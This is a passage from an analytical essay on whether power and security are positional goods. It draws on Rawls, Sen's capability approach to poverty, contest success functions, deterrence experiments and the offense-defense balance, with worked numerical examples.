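When *p* is 1.5, money is positional, since the household's effective amount shrinks when its opponent gets richer. Yet that amount still triples overall, even though the household falls further behind. The household ends up worse off only when *p* is about 2 or more. If the opponent's means had grown a thousandfold, the threshold would be about 1.5. So showing that power is positional does not show that people who fall behind end up worse off. That also requires knowing how positional power is, and Alberti and colleagues admit that there is no established way to measure this.

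### Is power the clearest case?

Pagano considers power a positional good because nobody can dominate unless somebody is dominated. Pagano and Vatiero extend the point to legal rights. If Ann has a legal claim to be paid, someone else has a duty to pay her. But one person's right does not require another person to have fewer rights. Two neighbors can each have a right that the other keep off their land, so each has a claim and a duty, and both may be glad of the arrangement.

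Votes and offices are a stronger example. When a council grows from nine seats to twelve, each member's share of the vote falls from a ninth to a twelfth. Freiman's *Equal Political Liberties* (2012) concludes from this that one person's authority over a community's direction comes at the expense of someone else's.

The political philosopher John Rawls gave this a central place in his theory of justice. He distinguished a liberty from its worth, which is its usefulness to the person who has it. A rich person and a poor one may both be free to travel, but the rich one can go further. Rawls accepted such differences if the inequality behind them gave the poorest more than they would otherwise have. But he made an exception for political liberties, arguing that everyone, rich or poor, must have a fair chance to hold office and influence political decisions. He called this the "fair value" of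 these liberties.

He made the exception because of what he called "the limited space of the public political forum". A minister can meet only so many people in a week, and voters will listen to only so many arguments. If the rich take up most of that time and attention, the poor can still say what they like, but few people will hear them. One person's holiday abroad does not crowd out another's in the same way, unless both want to go to the same place.

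Rawls therefore thought that a generous welfare state was not enough if it let a few people own most of the productive property, because those few would also control much of political life. He favored measures such as public funding of campaigns and limits on large contributions. A limit on contributions works like abolishing the second votes, since it can increase other people's influence without giving them any money.

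Freiman agrees that political influence is positional but doubts that making wealth more equal would help equalize influence. To gain political power for private ends, people need a motive as well as the means. The rich have the means to buy most of the world's combs, for example, but no motive to do so. If the government limits what people can earn in business, they may put more effort into getting favors from it. Freiman offers this as a reason for doubt and thinks only social science can settle the matter.

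There are also good reasons to doubt that all power is positional. One is that what people have influence over can grow even if their shares of influence stay the same. If a nine-member council's budget rises from $1 million to $10 million, each member still has a ninth of the vote but can do much more with it. Freiman objects that when an office gains authority over a new matter, it takes that authority from citizens, who used to decide for themselves. This is true if the council starts telling people what color to paint their doors, but not if it builds a flood wall that no resident could have built alone.

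Another reason is that there are many hierarchies. Freiman points out that people judge themselves by their standing in softball leagues, biology departments, churches and local jazz scenes, and that a richer society can afford more of these. Philosophers, for example, care little about how often doctors publish in medical journals. Vlad Tarko similarly argues, in an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, that markets tend to break up the worst status contests into competing hierarchies, while governments often try to prop up monopolistic ones.

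This reply works better for esteem than for power. Cass observes that winning a Paralympic event may do a great deal for an athlete's self-respect without protecting her from stigma elsewhere. The problem is worse for power. The president of a chess club can ignore the rankings of the local jazz scene, but her position doesn't protect her from a council that wants to demolish her house. Creating more hierarchies may also create more people at the bottom. Pagano and Vatiero repeat Plutarch's story that Julius Caesar said he would rather be first in a small village than second in Rome, but the villagers might not have wanted to rank below him.

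What the rich want to buy also matters. Cass recalls Adam Smith's account of great landowners who gave up their power over other people for "trinkets and baubles" and ended up no more important than prosperous tradesmen. For Smith, commerce made the rich less powerful by giving them other things to spend their money on.

### Which kinds of power are positional

The final say on a disputed question is completely positional. If a town has to choose between a road and a park, one side can win only if the other loses, and making everyone richer does not change that. Shares of influence are also completely positional, though what people can do with a given share may grow.

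Command over another person is positional in a different way. A person can have it only if someone else obeys, but it is possible for nobody to have it. If Crusoe and Friday both throw away their weapons, neither commands the other, and one man's freedom takes nothing from the other's. Unlike ruling, being left alone does not require anyone else to be subordinate.

The rules determine how positional money for lawyers and campaigns is, as they did in Clara's dispute with the developer. Savings that let a worker leave a bad employer are usually less positional, because their usefulness depends mainly on whether they will last until she finds another job. The ability to do things that nobody opposes, such as mending one's own roof, is hardly positional.

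Influence is therefore more positional than security. A household that grows richer but falls further behind wealthier ones will probably have less say when it disagrees with them about a road or a tax, but it won't necessarily be less safe.

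## Fixed ends whose means depend on what others have

A household may want to be safe without caring whether it is safer than its neighbors, yet it may need more money to stay safe when other people grow richer. The economist Amartya Sen analyzed this kind of case in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), a reply to researchers who had come to define poverty in rich countries by comparison with the rest of society.

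By an old standard based on nutrition and other basic needs, poverty among York's working class fell from 31 percent in 1936 to under 3 percent in 1951. The Labour Party's 1950 manifesto had already announced the end of destitution. The sociologist Peter Townsend later used a higher poverty line, 40 percent above the basic state assistance rate plus rent, and found that one Briton in seven was poor in 1960.

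Sen welcomed this correction but thought a purely relative definition went too far. If poverty is only the gap between the bottom tenth and everyone else, a famine that strikes the whole population, such as the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, might not increase it. And a man who can buy only one Cadillac a day is not poor just because his neighbors can buy two.

### The linen shirt

Sen took his alternative from Adam Smith. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of Europe in his own day a laborer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The laborer needs the shirt because other people wear them. But he wants to avoid shame altogether, rather than to be less ashamed than they are, so everyone in town could succeed at once.

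Sen uses "capability" to mean what a person is able to do or be, and distinguishes it from the commodities that make it possible. A bicycle is a commodity, and the ability to get around on it is a capability. Someone who cannot ride does not gain that capability by owning a bicycle. Sen concludes that poverty is absolute in capabilities but often relative in commodities. He distinguishes achieving less than others from achieving "absolutely less because of falling behind others".

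Some of his examples don't involve shame. Where most families own cars, the buses may be poor, so a family that could have managed without a car in a poorer society may be unable to get around. Where most households have freezers, shops may change in ways that make it harder to live without one. The food a person needs depends much less on how rich the neighbors are.

### Townsend's objection

Townsend's central complaint, in his 1985 reply to Sen, was that needs and even capabilities are "socially created" (quoted in Dos Santos 2017, *Poverty as Lack of Capabilities*). He also accused Sen of adapting the individualism of neoclassical economics, and objected that Sen gave no scientific criterion for putting hunger before other needs. *Capability Approach* (Bao and Liao 2022) offers some support for this last objection, citing evidence that even extremely poor households spend money on weddings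 and festivals.

Sen (1985), in *A Sociological Approach to the Measurement of Poverty*, answered that an "absolute" standard of poverty can change over time, differ between societies, and cover more than food. Customs may help to set the minimum, but whether a person reaches it does not depend on how many others do, so a hungry person is poor even if everyone else is hungry too.

Yamamori, an economist who has reexamined the exchange, thinks it ended in a misunderstanding between two people who both drew on Smith. That seems right about customs, since Sen agreed that they affect what people need. But Bao and Liao raise the harder problem that some capabilities may themselves be relative. Their main example is education, which they follow Hirsch in treating as a positional good.

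Sen could answer that a diploma is only a means and that the end is a decent job. But not everyone can reach that end if there are too few decent jobs. Sen's account works best for ends that everyone could reach at the same time.

### How the required means rise

Economists have turned Sen's idea into a formula for poverty lines. Many rich countries set the line at a constant share of average income, such as half. This is implausible, as IMF (2012) explains, because it assumes either that people care only about their relative position or that taking part in social life costs almost nothing in the poorest places. In *Weakly Relative Poverty*, Ravallion and Chen instead proposed a line with a fixed part and a part that rises with the average. *More Relatively-Poor People in a Less Absolutely-Poor World* presents a later version, which starts at $1.25 a day and then rises by 50 cents for each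 extra dollar of average consumption.

A similar formula can describe power, with opponents' means in place of average income:

*m* = *a* + *b* × *c*

Here *m* is what a person needs to secure some end, *a* is what the person would need if opponents had nothing, and *c* is the opponents' means. *b* is how much more the person needs for each extra dollar that opponents have. A person with means *r* has enough if *r* is at least *m*.

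If *b* is zero, other people's wealth makes no difference. If *a* is zero, only the ratio *r*/*c* matters, and the second step of the argument about shared wealth depends on this. For physical safety, that is as implausible as a purely proportional poverty line, since a house without a door is not safe just because the local thieves are poor too.

Only opponents belong in *c*. Ravallion and Chen report a study of Malawi in which very poor people gained more from having better-off friends and neighbors than they lost by comparison with them. The people who made linen shirts customary presumably did not buy them to shame the laborer, but an opponent in a lawsuit may spend more because the household can now afford a better lawyer.

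### Safety, a fair hearing and a political voice

A household could count as physically safe enough if the chance of someone injuring a member stays below, say, one in a thousand a year. Part of the cost of meeting that standard is fixed and covers things like a sound door and a phone. The rest depends on the resources of people who might attack and on the price of defending against them.

A person gets a fair hearing if the court considers the best evidence and arguments for their side and applies the law correctly to the facts. Agmon (2020), in *Undercutting Justice*, explains why getting one can depend on what the other side spends. In the adversarial systems of Britain and America, the judge is largely passive, while each side's lawyers find the experts, question the witnesses and build the legal argument. The usual defense of this method is that two one-sided cases cancel each other's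 biases and leave the judge best placed to find the truth.

That is hard to believe if one case is much better prepared than the other. Agmon concludes that the defense works only if both sides have adequate and equal representation, or at least an equal opportunity to have it. Adequacy corresponds to *a*, and equality makes *b* positive. If a litigant had to match the opponent dollar for dollar, *b* would be 1. It could exceed 1 against large companies, which Kaplan and Paldor (2023) say enjoy economies of scale because they are in court so often. But Agmon also thinks money is unlikely to change the result where the evidence is sufficient and the law is clear, so *b* is close to zero in such cases.

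A fair hearing may not be a wholly absolute end. If only the right result matters, equal representation is just a means to it. But Agmon holds that people can validly complain about an unfair procedure even when the result is correct. If unequal lawyers make a trial unfair in itself, part of what the litigant wants is comparative. That want still isn't zero-sum, because both sides can be equally well represented.

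In politics, having enough might mean that officials consider one's case before they decide. This is less than winning, which only one side can do. Suppose an official reads 100 letters a week, picked at random from all that arrive. To have one letter read in an average week, a group must send one for every 99 that others send. If others send 990, it needs to send 10. If others increase their letters a hundredfold, to 99,000, the group needs to send 1,000, so it falls short if it can send only 100, even though that is ten times as many as before.

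Here *a* is practically zero, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the ratio, even though having a letter read is an absolute achievement. Being heard is also partly a positional good, since at most 100 groups can have a letter read in any week.

### When ten times as much is enough

The same household, whose $2,000 grows to $20,000 while its opponents' $20,000 grows to $2 million, could spend its money on either of two problems. The first is a gang of burglars who spread their money over many houses, so *b* is only 0.005. The second is a company that can put all its money into a single lawsuit, and *b* is 0.05.

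| | Fixed part, *a* | Needed before | Needed after | What the household has after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety from burglars | $1,900 | $2,000 | $11,900 | $20,000 |
| A fair hearing | $1,000 | $2,000 | $101,000 | $20,000 |

The household begins with just enough for either purpose. Afterward it can protect itself from the burglars with $8,100 to spare, although it now has a hundredth of their means instead of a tenth. But it has only about a fifth of what it needs in court.

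The outcomes differ because the opponents' means accounted for 5 percent of the original requirement in the burglary case and 50 percent in the lawsuit. If that share is *s*, a hundredfold rise in those means multiplies the requirement by 1 + 99*s*. A household that began with just enough and now has ten times as much still has enough only if *s* is no more than one eleventh, or about 9 percent.

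If both sides' means had grown tenfold, the household would have enough in both cases, because its requirement could grow at most tenfold. Ravallion and Chen similarly require a measure of poverty to fall when all incomes rise in the same proportion.

But a tenfold gain may not be enough a second time. If the household's means grow tenfold again and the burglars' a hundredfold, the household will have $200,000 and need about $1 million. As long as *b* stays above zero and opponents' means keep growing faster, the household will eventually fall short. But the formula may stop being accurate before then. Agmon notes that even enormous spending on lawyers can achieve only so much, so the means needed to counter it may stop rising too.

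World poverty figures show the same possibility on a large scale. Ravallion and Chen estimate that the number of absolutely poor people in developing countries fell between 1981 and 2005, while the total number below their partly rising poverty line increased. They based the line's slope on how national poverty lines vary with average consumption, so the estimates are only indirect evidence about what people were able to do. The World Bank (2025) still reports a poverty line that rises with a country's income.

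### A middle view

On this account, security is not comparative in itself. If everyone in a town becomes safer from attack by the same amount, they are all more secure, even though their relative positions are unchanged. If a war endangers them all equally, they are all less secure, but a purely comparative definition of security would not count this loss, just as a purely relative definition of poverty could fail to count the Dutch famine.

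But people can get much richer and still lack what they need. The household in the lawsuit has ten times as much money as before but has lost its fair hearing. Peacock, writing about Sen's theory, calls people "affluent poor" if they have plenty of money but lack an essential social capability.

The security of people who receive shared wealth therefore depends on whether they have the means each end requires. Neither a wider gap nor a higher income is enough to determine this.

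### Taking rivals out of it

We can test whether an end is comparative in itself by asking whether people could still achieve it if their rivals' means no longer mattered. Suppose children at a school are ashamed unless they wear shoes as expensive as their classmates'. If the school gives everyone a free uniform and bans other clothes, they can avoid that shame however rich their classmates' parents are. If it hands out plain shoes without banning others, richer families can buy better ones and the shame may return. First place in a race, by contrast, is comparative in itself, because no such rule could give it to every child.

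The same difficulty arises with lawyers. The economist Robert Frank argues that the well-off could pay higher taxes to fund competent representation for everyone without giving up the special things they want, since the taxes would not change who can outbid whom. But this representation would mainly meet the fixed part of a litigant's need, since a rich opponent could still hire a better lawyer. The legal philosopher Frederick Wilmot-Smith goes further. According to Gilles and Friedman's review of his work, he wants to equalize the market for legal services itself, so that powerful people cannot distort the law in their favor.

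Limiting what the rich can spend would keep *c* from growing, but *Leveling Down Legal Resources* replies to Agmon that reducing rich parties' legal resources could make the courts less accurate overall. Suppose the richer side is in the right in half of all cases. With unequal lawyers, the court decides correctly in 95 percent of the cases where the richer side is right and 60 percent of those where the poorer side is, for an average of 77.5 percent. If equal but weaker lawyers bring both figures to 75 percent, the court makes more mistakes in total, though a poor litigant who is in the right now wins 75 percent of the time instead of 60 percent.

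Being heard in politics can pass the test too. If the official holds a public meeting and gives each group three minutes to speak, a group no longer needs to send more letters when others do. But if the meeting lasts an hour, only twenty groups can speak, and money may again affect which ones do.

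## How safety changes when both sides grow: contest models

In many conflicts, extra strength only improves the odds, whereas the formula for required means treats success as a matter of having enough. A well-funded litigant, for example, can still lose to a poor one. Economists describe such conflicts with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning based on both sides' strength or effort. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies the idea to combat, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. The formula can be used to calculate how a weaker side's chance of winning changes when both sides grow.

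### Two formulas

The economist Gordon Tullock used one of these formulas in 1980 to study groups that spend money competing for a privilege, such as a monopoly. If the weaker side has strength *x* and the stronger side has strength *y*, the weaker side's chance of winning is

*p* = *x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

Economists call this the ratio form because only the ratio of *x* to *y* matters. *m* measures how decisive superior strength is. If *m* is close to zero, the contest is almost a coin toss. If *m* is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. As *m* gets very large, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 1.

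Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, depends on how far ahead the stronger side is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*y* − *x*)))

Here exp(*z*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*, and *k* measures how much each unit of the lead counts.

Suppose the two sides start with strengths of 1 and 4. In the ratio form with an *m* of 1, the weaker side wins 20 percent of the time. If both become ten times as strong, its chance is still 20 percent. If its strength grows tenfold and its rival's grows a hundredfold, its chance falls to 10/410, or 2.4 percent. In the difference form with a *k* of 0.1, the weaker side starts with a chance of about 43 percent. If both become ten times as strong, its chance falls to about 5 percent, because the gap between them widens from 3 to 30.

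| Strengths of the two sides | Ratio form, *m* = 0.5 | Ratio form, *m* = 1 | Ratio form, *m* = 2 | Difference form, *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 33% | 20% | 6% | 43% |
| 10 and 40 | 33% | 20% | 6% | 5% |
| 10 and 400 | 14% | 2.4% | 0.06% | almost 0 |
| 10 and 13 | 47% | 43% | 37% | 43% |

In the last row, both sides have gained 9 units. In the ratio form, this brings the weaker side's chance of winning much closer to even, but in the difference form its chance stays the same. So whether an equal payment to everyone would help the weaker side in a contest depends on which formula is right.

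### What the formulas assume

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both formulas from axioms, or properties a contest might be expected to have. The formulas share some axioms, for example that more effort improves a side's chance of winning, that two sides making the same effort have the same chance, and that a third party's effort does not affect the odds between two others. The ratio form also requires that the chances stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number, while the difference form requires that they stay the same when everyone's effort rises by the same amount.

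So the weaker side's steady 20 percent is an assumption built into the ratio form, not a discovery about conflict. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of formulas between the two that satisfies a mixture of the two requirements.

*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) explains that the two forms can also result from different kinds of luck. Suppose the side that performs better wins. The ratio form can arise if performance is strength multiplied by luck, and the difference form can arise if it is strength plus luck. For example, two farmers might compete for the larger harvest. If the weather can halve or double either harvest, the smaller farm has the same chance when both farms are ten times as large, because the effect of luck grows with them. But if the weather only adds or removes a few sacks, it can reverse a contest between 1 sack and 4 but not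 one between 10 and 40.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground, where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. In that form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. He thought the difference form was better where the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. In the difference form with a *k* of 0.1, an unarmed side still has a 40 percent chance of winning against a rival with a strength of 4, but only a 2 percent chance against a rival with a strength of 40.

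In the difference form, the value of *k* also depends on the units used to measure resources. If all prices rise tenfold, including lawyers' fees, two litigants with ten times as many dollars can buy only as much legal work as before. Their chances should not change, so *k* has to fall to a tenth of its old value. Growth by the same factor hurts the weaker side only if both sides can do more, for example by hiring lawyers for more hours.

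### When nobody wins, or evidence runs out

Both formulas assume that one side wins, but a person who only wants to keep her home may be content with a draw. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the ratio form that allows for draws by adding a constant to the bottom of the fraction. The constant acts as if it were the fixed strength of a third contestant, nature, which wins when the two sides draw.

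If the constant is 5 and *m* is 1, a rival with a strength of 4 defeats someone with a strength of 1 in 4/(5 + 1 + 4), or 40 percent, of contests. If both become ten times as strong, the figure rises to 73 percent. The weaker side is less safe even though both sides grew equally, because the obstacles that lead to draws, such as distance or bad roads, did not grow with them.

In court, growth can have the opposite effect. Jia and colleagues also discuss a model in which a judge weighs evidence from both sides, and spending more makes a side more likely to find a piece of evidence of fixed value. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of spending pays for one search with a 10 percent chance of success. If only one side finds evidence, it wins. Otherwise each side has an even chance of winning.

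A litigant who can pay for 1 search, against an opponent who can pay for 4, wins 38 percent of the time. With 10 searches against 400, her chance falls to 33 percent. With 100 against 40,000, both sides are almost certain to find their evidence, and her chance rises to 50 percent. Her opponent can now pay for 400 searches for each of hers, up from 4 at the start, yet she is more likely to win. This happens only if there is a limited amount of useful evidence to find. If her opponent could keep spending on delays and appeals, her chance might never recover.

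### When attacking costs too much

People may also be safe because nobody thinks attacking them is worthwhile. A side that could win may still leave the other alone if it would lose too much by fighting, as in Powell's model of trade between states.

Suppose the stronger side attacks only if its chance of winning times the value of the prize exceeds the damage it would suffer. The prize is worth 50, and the damage is six times the weaker side's strength. The chance of winning is given by the ratio form with *m* = 1.

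| Strengths of the two sides | Value of the prize | Attacker's expected gain | Damage to the attacker | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 50 | 40 | 6 | Yes |
| 10 and 400 | 50 | 49 | 60 | No |
| 10 and 400 | 500 | 488 | 60 | Yes |

In the second row, the weaker side would almost certainly lose a fight, yet it is safer than before. An attacker cannot gain more than 50, so once the weaker side's strength exceeds about 8.3, an attack is not worthwhile however strong the attacker is. If the prize also grows tenfold, the weaker side needs a strength of about 83 for the same protection.

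The damage can be nonviolent. For example, a tenant who can afford to fight an eviction for a year costs her landlord a year of legal fees, even if she loses.

Absolute growth protects the weaker side here because the damage it can do to the attacker depends only on its own strength. If the attacker learned to shield itself as it grew, the damage might depend on the ratio of their strengths instead. For example, damage of 24*x*/*y* would also start at 6, but it would fall to 0.6 when the weaker side's strength reached 10 and the attacker's reached 400.

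The prize must also grow more slowly than the weaker side's ability to do harm. This is more likely if the attacker wants a strip of land whose value hardly changes than if it wants the weaker side's money. The attacker must also believe that the weaker side will fight back, and care about the damage as much as before. A landlord who wants to evict a tenant out of spite may hardly notice legal fees that would have stopped him when he was poorer.

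A more valuable prize can end a peace in which neither side is armed. Hirshleifer points out that such a peace is impossible in the ratio form, because the first side to get even one weapon would win everything. It can last in the difference form. If neither side is armed and *k* is 0.04, one unit of arms raises a side's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. When the prize is worth 100, that increase is worth about 1, so neither side gains by arming if a unit of arms also costs 1. When the prize is worth 1,000, the increase is worth about 10, and both sides have a reason to arm.

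Hirshleifer also shows that one side may give up while the other arms. In his example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, while the second spends nothing and gets 6.7 percent of the prize. The second side cannot do better by fighting, even though the two sides are equally able to fight.

### Experiments on deterrence

In Smith, Houser and colleagues' *The Costs of Conflict*, two sides either pay for arms every round to keep an armed peace, or fight once, after which the winner takes all the remaining income. Suppose they compete for 100 a round over five rounds, and a fight permanently destroys a fifth of that income. Peace then leaves the two sides with more in total only if their combined arms cost less than 25 a round. More arms make war more attractive in this case, because they raise the cost of peace without making war more destructive.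 If a fight instead destroys 1 percent of the income for each unit spent on arms, peace leaves them with more at every level of arms.

In one experiment, pairs of people chose how heavily to arm and then decided whether to split a resource or fight over it. They cooperated nearly a third more when the damage from fighting rose with the amount of arms. When arms were cheaper, they armed more heavily and also cooperated more. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lacomba and others in which people cooperated more when the loser could destroy the resource before the winner took it.

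Even in peace, the two sides in this model divide the resource in proportion to their arms, so a side with 10 units against 400 gets 2.4 percent. The weaker side's ability to do damage can prevent a war, but it does not increase that side's share.

Abbink (2019) tested deterrence in a game where only the better-armed player could strike. A strike almost wiped out the victim's earnings and left the victim unable to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace, and deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's weapons. Trade made confrontation less likely but did not necessarily slow the arms race. A victim could not count on harming the attacker in return, unlike in the example with damage of 6*x*, so each player had good reason to watch what weapons the other might own.

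The effect of unequal strength can also depend on how people bargain. *The Role of Power Imbalance for the Emergence of Conflict* reports an experiment in which players knew their relative fighting strengths before bargaining. Greater inequality in strength led to more fighting when players made their own demands, but had no significant effect when they received a mediator's proposal.

### Why the poorer side may fight harder

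In the examples with fixed strengths, the stronger side uses everything it has. But people usually have other uses for their resources. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that this gives the poorer side reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting, and that it often improves its position relative to the richer side.

Suppose two villages have 40 and 80 workers. Each worker either farms, adding a sack of grain to a common pool, or fights for a share of it. The villages divide the grain in proportion to their number of fighters, as in the ratio form with *m* = 1.

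If each village sends half its workers to fight, the poorer one has 20 fighters against 40 and gets a third of the 60 sacks. If it moved one more worker from farming to fighting, it would lose its third of the sack he would have grown but take about two thirds of a sack from the other village. The richer village would lose two thirds of a sack by the same move and gain only about one third, so it does better to send some fighters back to the fields.

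When each village has 30 fighters, neither can do better by changing its plans. The poorer village uses 75 percent of its workers to fight, and the richer one uses 37.5 percent. They split the 60 sacks equally, so the village with a third of the workers gets half the grain. But both would have been better off farming in peace and keeping their own harvests of 40 and 80 sacks.

The richer side widens its lead only if having more fighters is decisive enough. If *m* is 5, the poorer village sends all 40 of its workers to fight and the richer one sends about 48. The poorer village then gets 29 percent of the grain, though it has a third of the workers.

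Unequal growth does less harm in this model than one would expect from the ratio of resources. Suppose the two sides start with resources of 1 and 4, and *m* is 1. The poorer side puts everything into fighting, while the richer side uses less than a third of its resources for fighting and the rest for production. The poorer side gets 45 percent of the income. If its resources grow to 10 and its rival's to 400, the rival puts only about 54 into fighting, because beyond that point production adds more to its income. The poorer side then gets 16 percent, much more than the 2.4 percent it would get if both sides put everything into fighting. Its income rises from 1.2 to 54, even though its share has fallen.

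However, these gains depend on a pool that both sides can seize. A worker whose wages belong to her by law cannot take a richer person's income by fighting for it. Politics may be closer to Hirshleifer's model, since groups compete over taxes and public spending. He offered the paradox as an explanation for redistribution from rich to poor. But if the richer group came to value winning for its own sake, it might devote more of its resources to the contest.

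Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. The results supported the paradox of power. People mostly chose what was best for themselves given the other player's choice, as the model predicts, but they cooperated somewhat more than it implies. Those who kept the same partner throughout cooperated more than those who changed partners every round. Cooperation had also increased by the sixteenth round, which suggests that some people learned to cooperate.

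Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, gave people different starting resources and used different contest formulas. Most spent too much on preparing for a fight, but many compromised even when fighting would have earned them more. If the same holds outside the laboratory, the models may underestimate how much people arm and overestimate how often they attack.

### Telling the cases apart

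The claim that prosperity brings no safety when rivals grow faster is exactly right if the chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two sides' strengths (the ratio form), both sides use all their strength, and nothing deters an attack. It is too weak if luck or natural obstacles do not grow with the two sides, because the weaker side then becomes less safe even when both grow equally. It is false if the weaker side can do more harm to an attacker than the prize is worth, or if both sides reach a point where further spending achieves little.

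Data on past contests have not shown which formula is best. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, explain that researchers rarely observe effort directly, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties. Different formulas can also fit the same results almost equally well. In basketball data, Jia found most support for a version of the difference form in which luck follows a bell curve. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, developed a formula that includes the ratio and difference forms as limiting cases and estimated it on battles. The ratio form fit seventeenth-century European battles. Hwang could not test the difference form on Second World War records, because they give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power.

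Even a clear result from old battles would be weak evidence about lawsuits or elections. A better test would compare contests of the same kind with the same ratio of resources but different totals. Researchers could compare similar lawsuits in which the two sides spent $10,000 and $40,000 with others in which they spent $100,000 and $400,000, after adjusting for legal fees. If the poorer side won equally often in both groups, that would support the ratio form. If it won less often in the expensive cases, the difference form would be more plausible. If it won more often, there might be little useful evidence left for the extra money to uncover.

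Lawsuits that reach court cannot show how many people were safe because nobody sued them. To test deterrence, researchers would need to know whether landlords start fewer evictions against tenants who can afford a long case, even when the landlords have grown richer faster than the tenants. They would also need to know how much the landlords stand to gain, since a tenant's savings may protect her while her flat could rent for $1,000 a month but not once it could rent for $10,000.

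## Whether cheap defense can make relative strength matter less

Where protection is much cheaper than attack, a household could be safe from people much richer than itself. For example, a steel door might cost $500, while getting through it costs a burglar $5,000 in tools and time. On this view, a rival's greater strength is dangerous mainly where attack is cheap. The standard contest formulas leave out this difference. They give equally strong sides equal chances, as though a dollar spent on attack always did as much as a dollar spent on defense.

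### The security dilemma

The idea comes largely from the study of war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asks when a state can make itself safer without endangering others. Many of the steps that make one state more secure make others less secure, even if it has no wish to harm them. This is called the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Private citizens have easier options, such as barring their windows or moving to a safer neighborhood, which alarm nobody except criminals.

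Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether defensive arms can be distinguished from offensive ones. When Hobbes's farmer sees his neighbor hire ten armed men, he cannot tell whether they are guards or raiders. If the neighbor built a wall instead, the farmer would have less to fear, because a wall cannot be used to invade his farm.

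A cost advantage for defense also lets arms races die down. Suppose one country adds 100 to its forces. If its rival can restore its safety by adding 50, the first country can answer with 25, and so on, the additions will never total more than 200. If each side instead had to add 1.5 times what the other had just added, the additions would keep growing until something else stopped them.

Jervis combines the two conditions into four situations:

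| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive arms look alike | Even peaceful states arm heavily and have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually all be safe |
| Defensive and offensive arms look different | Peaceful states can arm without alarming each other, but conquest is possible | Peaceful states need no offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them |

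Jervis thinks that most periods of history come closest to the top right. By 1914, trenches and machine guns had given defense an overwhelming advantage, but Europe resembled the top left because its leaders believed that attack had a great advantage and that whoever moved first would win. If the leaders had understood this, he argues, they would have been in the bottom right, and each army would have rushed to its own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

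A weaker state can be fairly secure when its rival lacks the means to attack. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. To attack Japan, an American fleet would therefore have had to cross the ocean without protected bases while Japanese submarines and destroyers wore it down. This arrangement suited Japan as long as it wanted only to keep what it had.

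### How large a gap a defender can survive

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) define the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker would have to spend $3 million to take the territory, the balance is 3:1.

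Suppose a small country has resources of 100, its rival has 1,000, and an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender to break through. The small country spends 40 on defending its border, so the rival would need to spend 120 on the attack. But the rival has other borders to guard and other things to pay for, and can spare only 100. The small country is therefore safe with a tenth of its rival's resources. If both kept spending the same proportions, it would stay safe until the rival had twelve times its resources.

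If both countries' resources grow tenfold, the small country is as safe as before. But suppose its resources grow tenfold and its rival's grow a hundredfold. The small country can now spend 400 on defense, so the rival needs 1,200 to defeat it and can spare 10,000. The small country would be safe only if the balance were above 25:1. With a fixed balance, safety still depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources. Cheap defense lets the weaker side survive a larger gap, but if the gap keeps widening, it will eventually be too large.

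Critics have objected that nobody can measure the balance between offense and defense. Glaser and Kaufmann reply that these critics exaggerate the difficulty, but informed people have often misjudged the balance. Leaders overrated attack before 1914, and Britain and France overrated defense before 1940. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, some analysts concluded that $20,000 missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks a poor investment. Jervis reports that closer study soon cast doubt on that conclusion.

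There is also no single offense-defense balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define a balance for a particular kind of attack, objective and set of opponents. A country may be hard to invade but easy to hack. They also point out that the ratio of attack spending to defense spending needed for a successful attack may change as spending grows. If $3 million is just enough to overcome $1 million of defenses, $6 million may be more or less than is needed to overcome $2 million.

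### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which a state can stop matching its rival. In the general view, as Jervis describes it, defense against them is impossible, but attack makes no sense either, because the victim would destroy the attacker in return. This is the deterrence condition from the contest models, with damage greater than any prize. Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons would survive a surprise attack for the state to retaliate. Once a state has that, more weapons add little to its security. In 1978, the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and most of that paid for backup systems.

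Suppose a small nuclear power can deter any attack as long as 20 of its warheads would get through. It keeps 100 on submarines that nobody can find. It is then as safe from a rival with 10,000 warheads as from one with 1,000, because neither rival can target the submarines.

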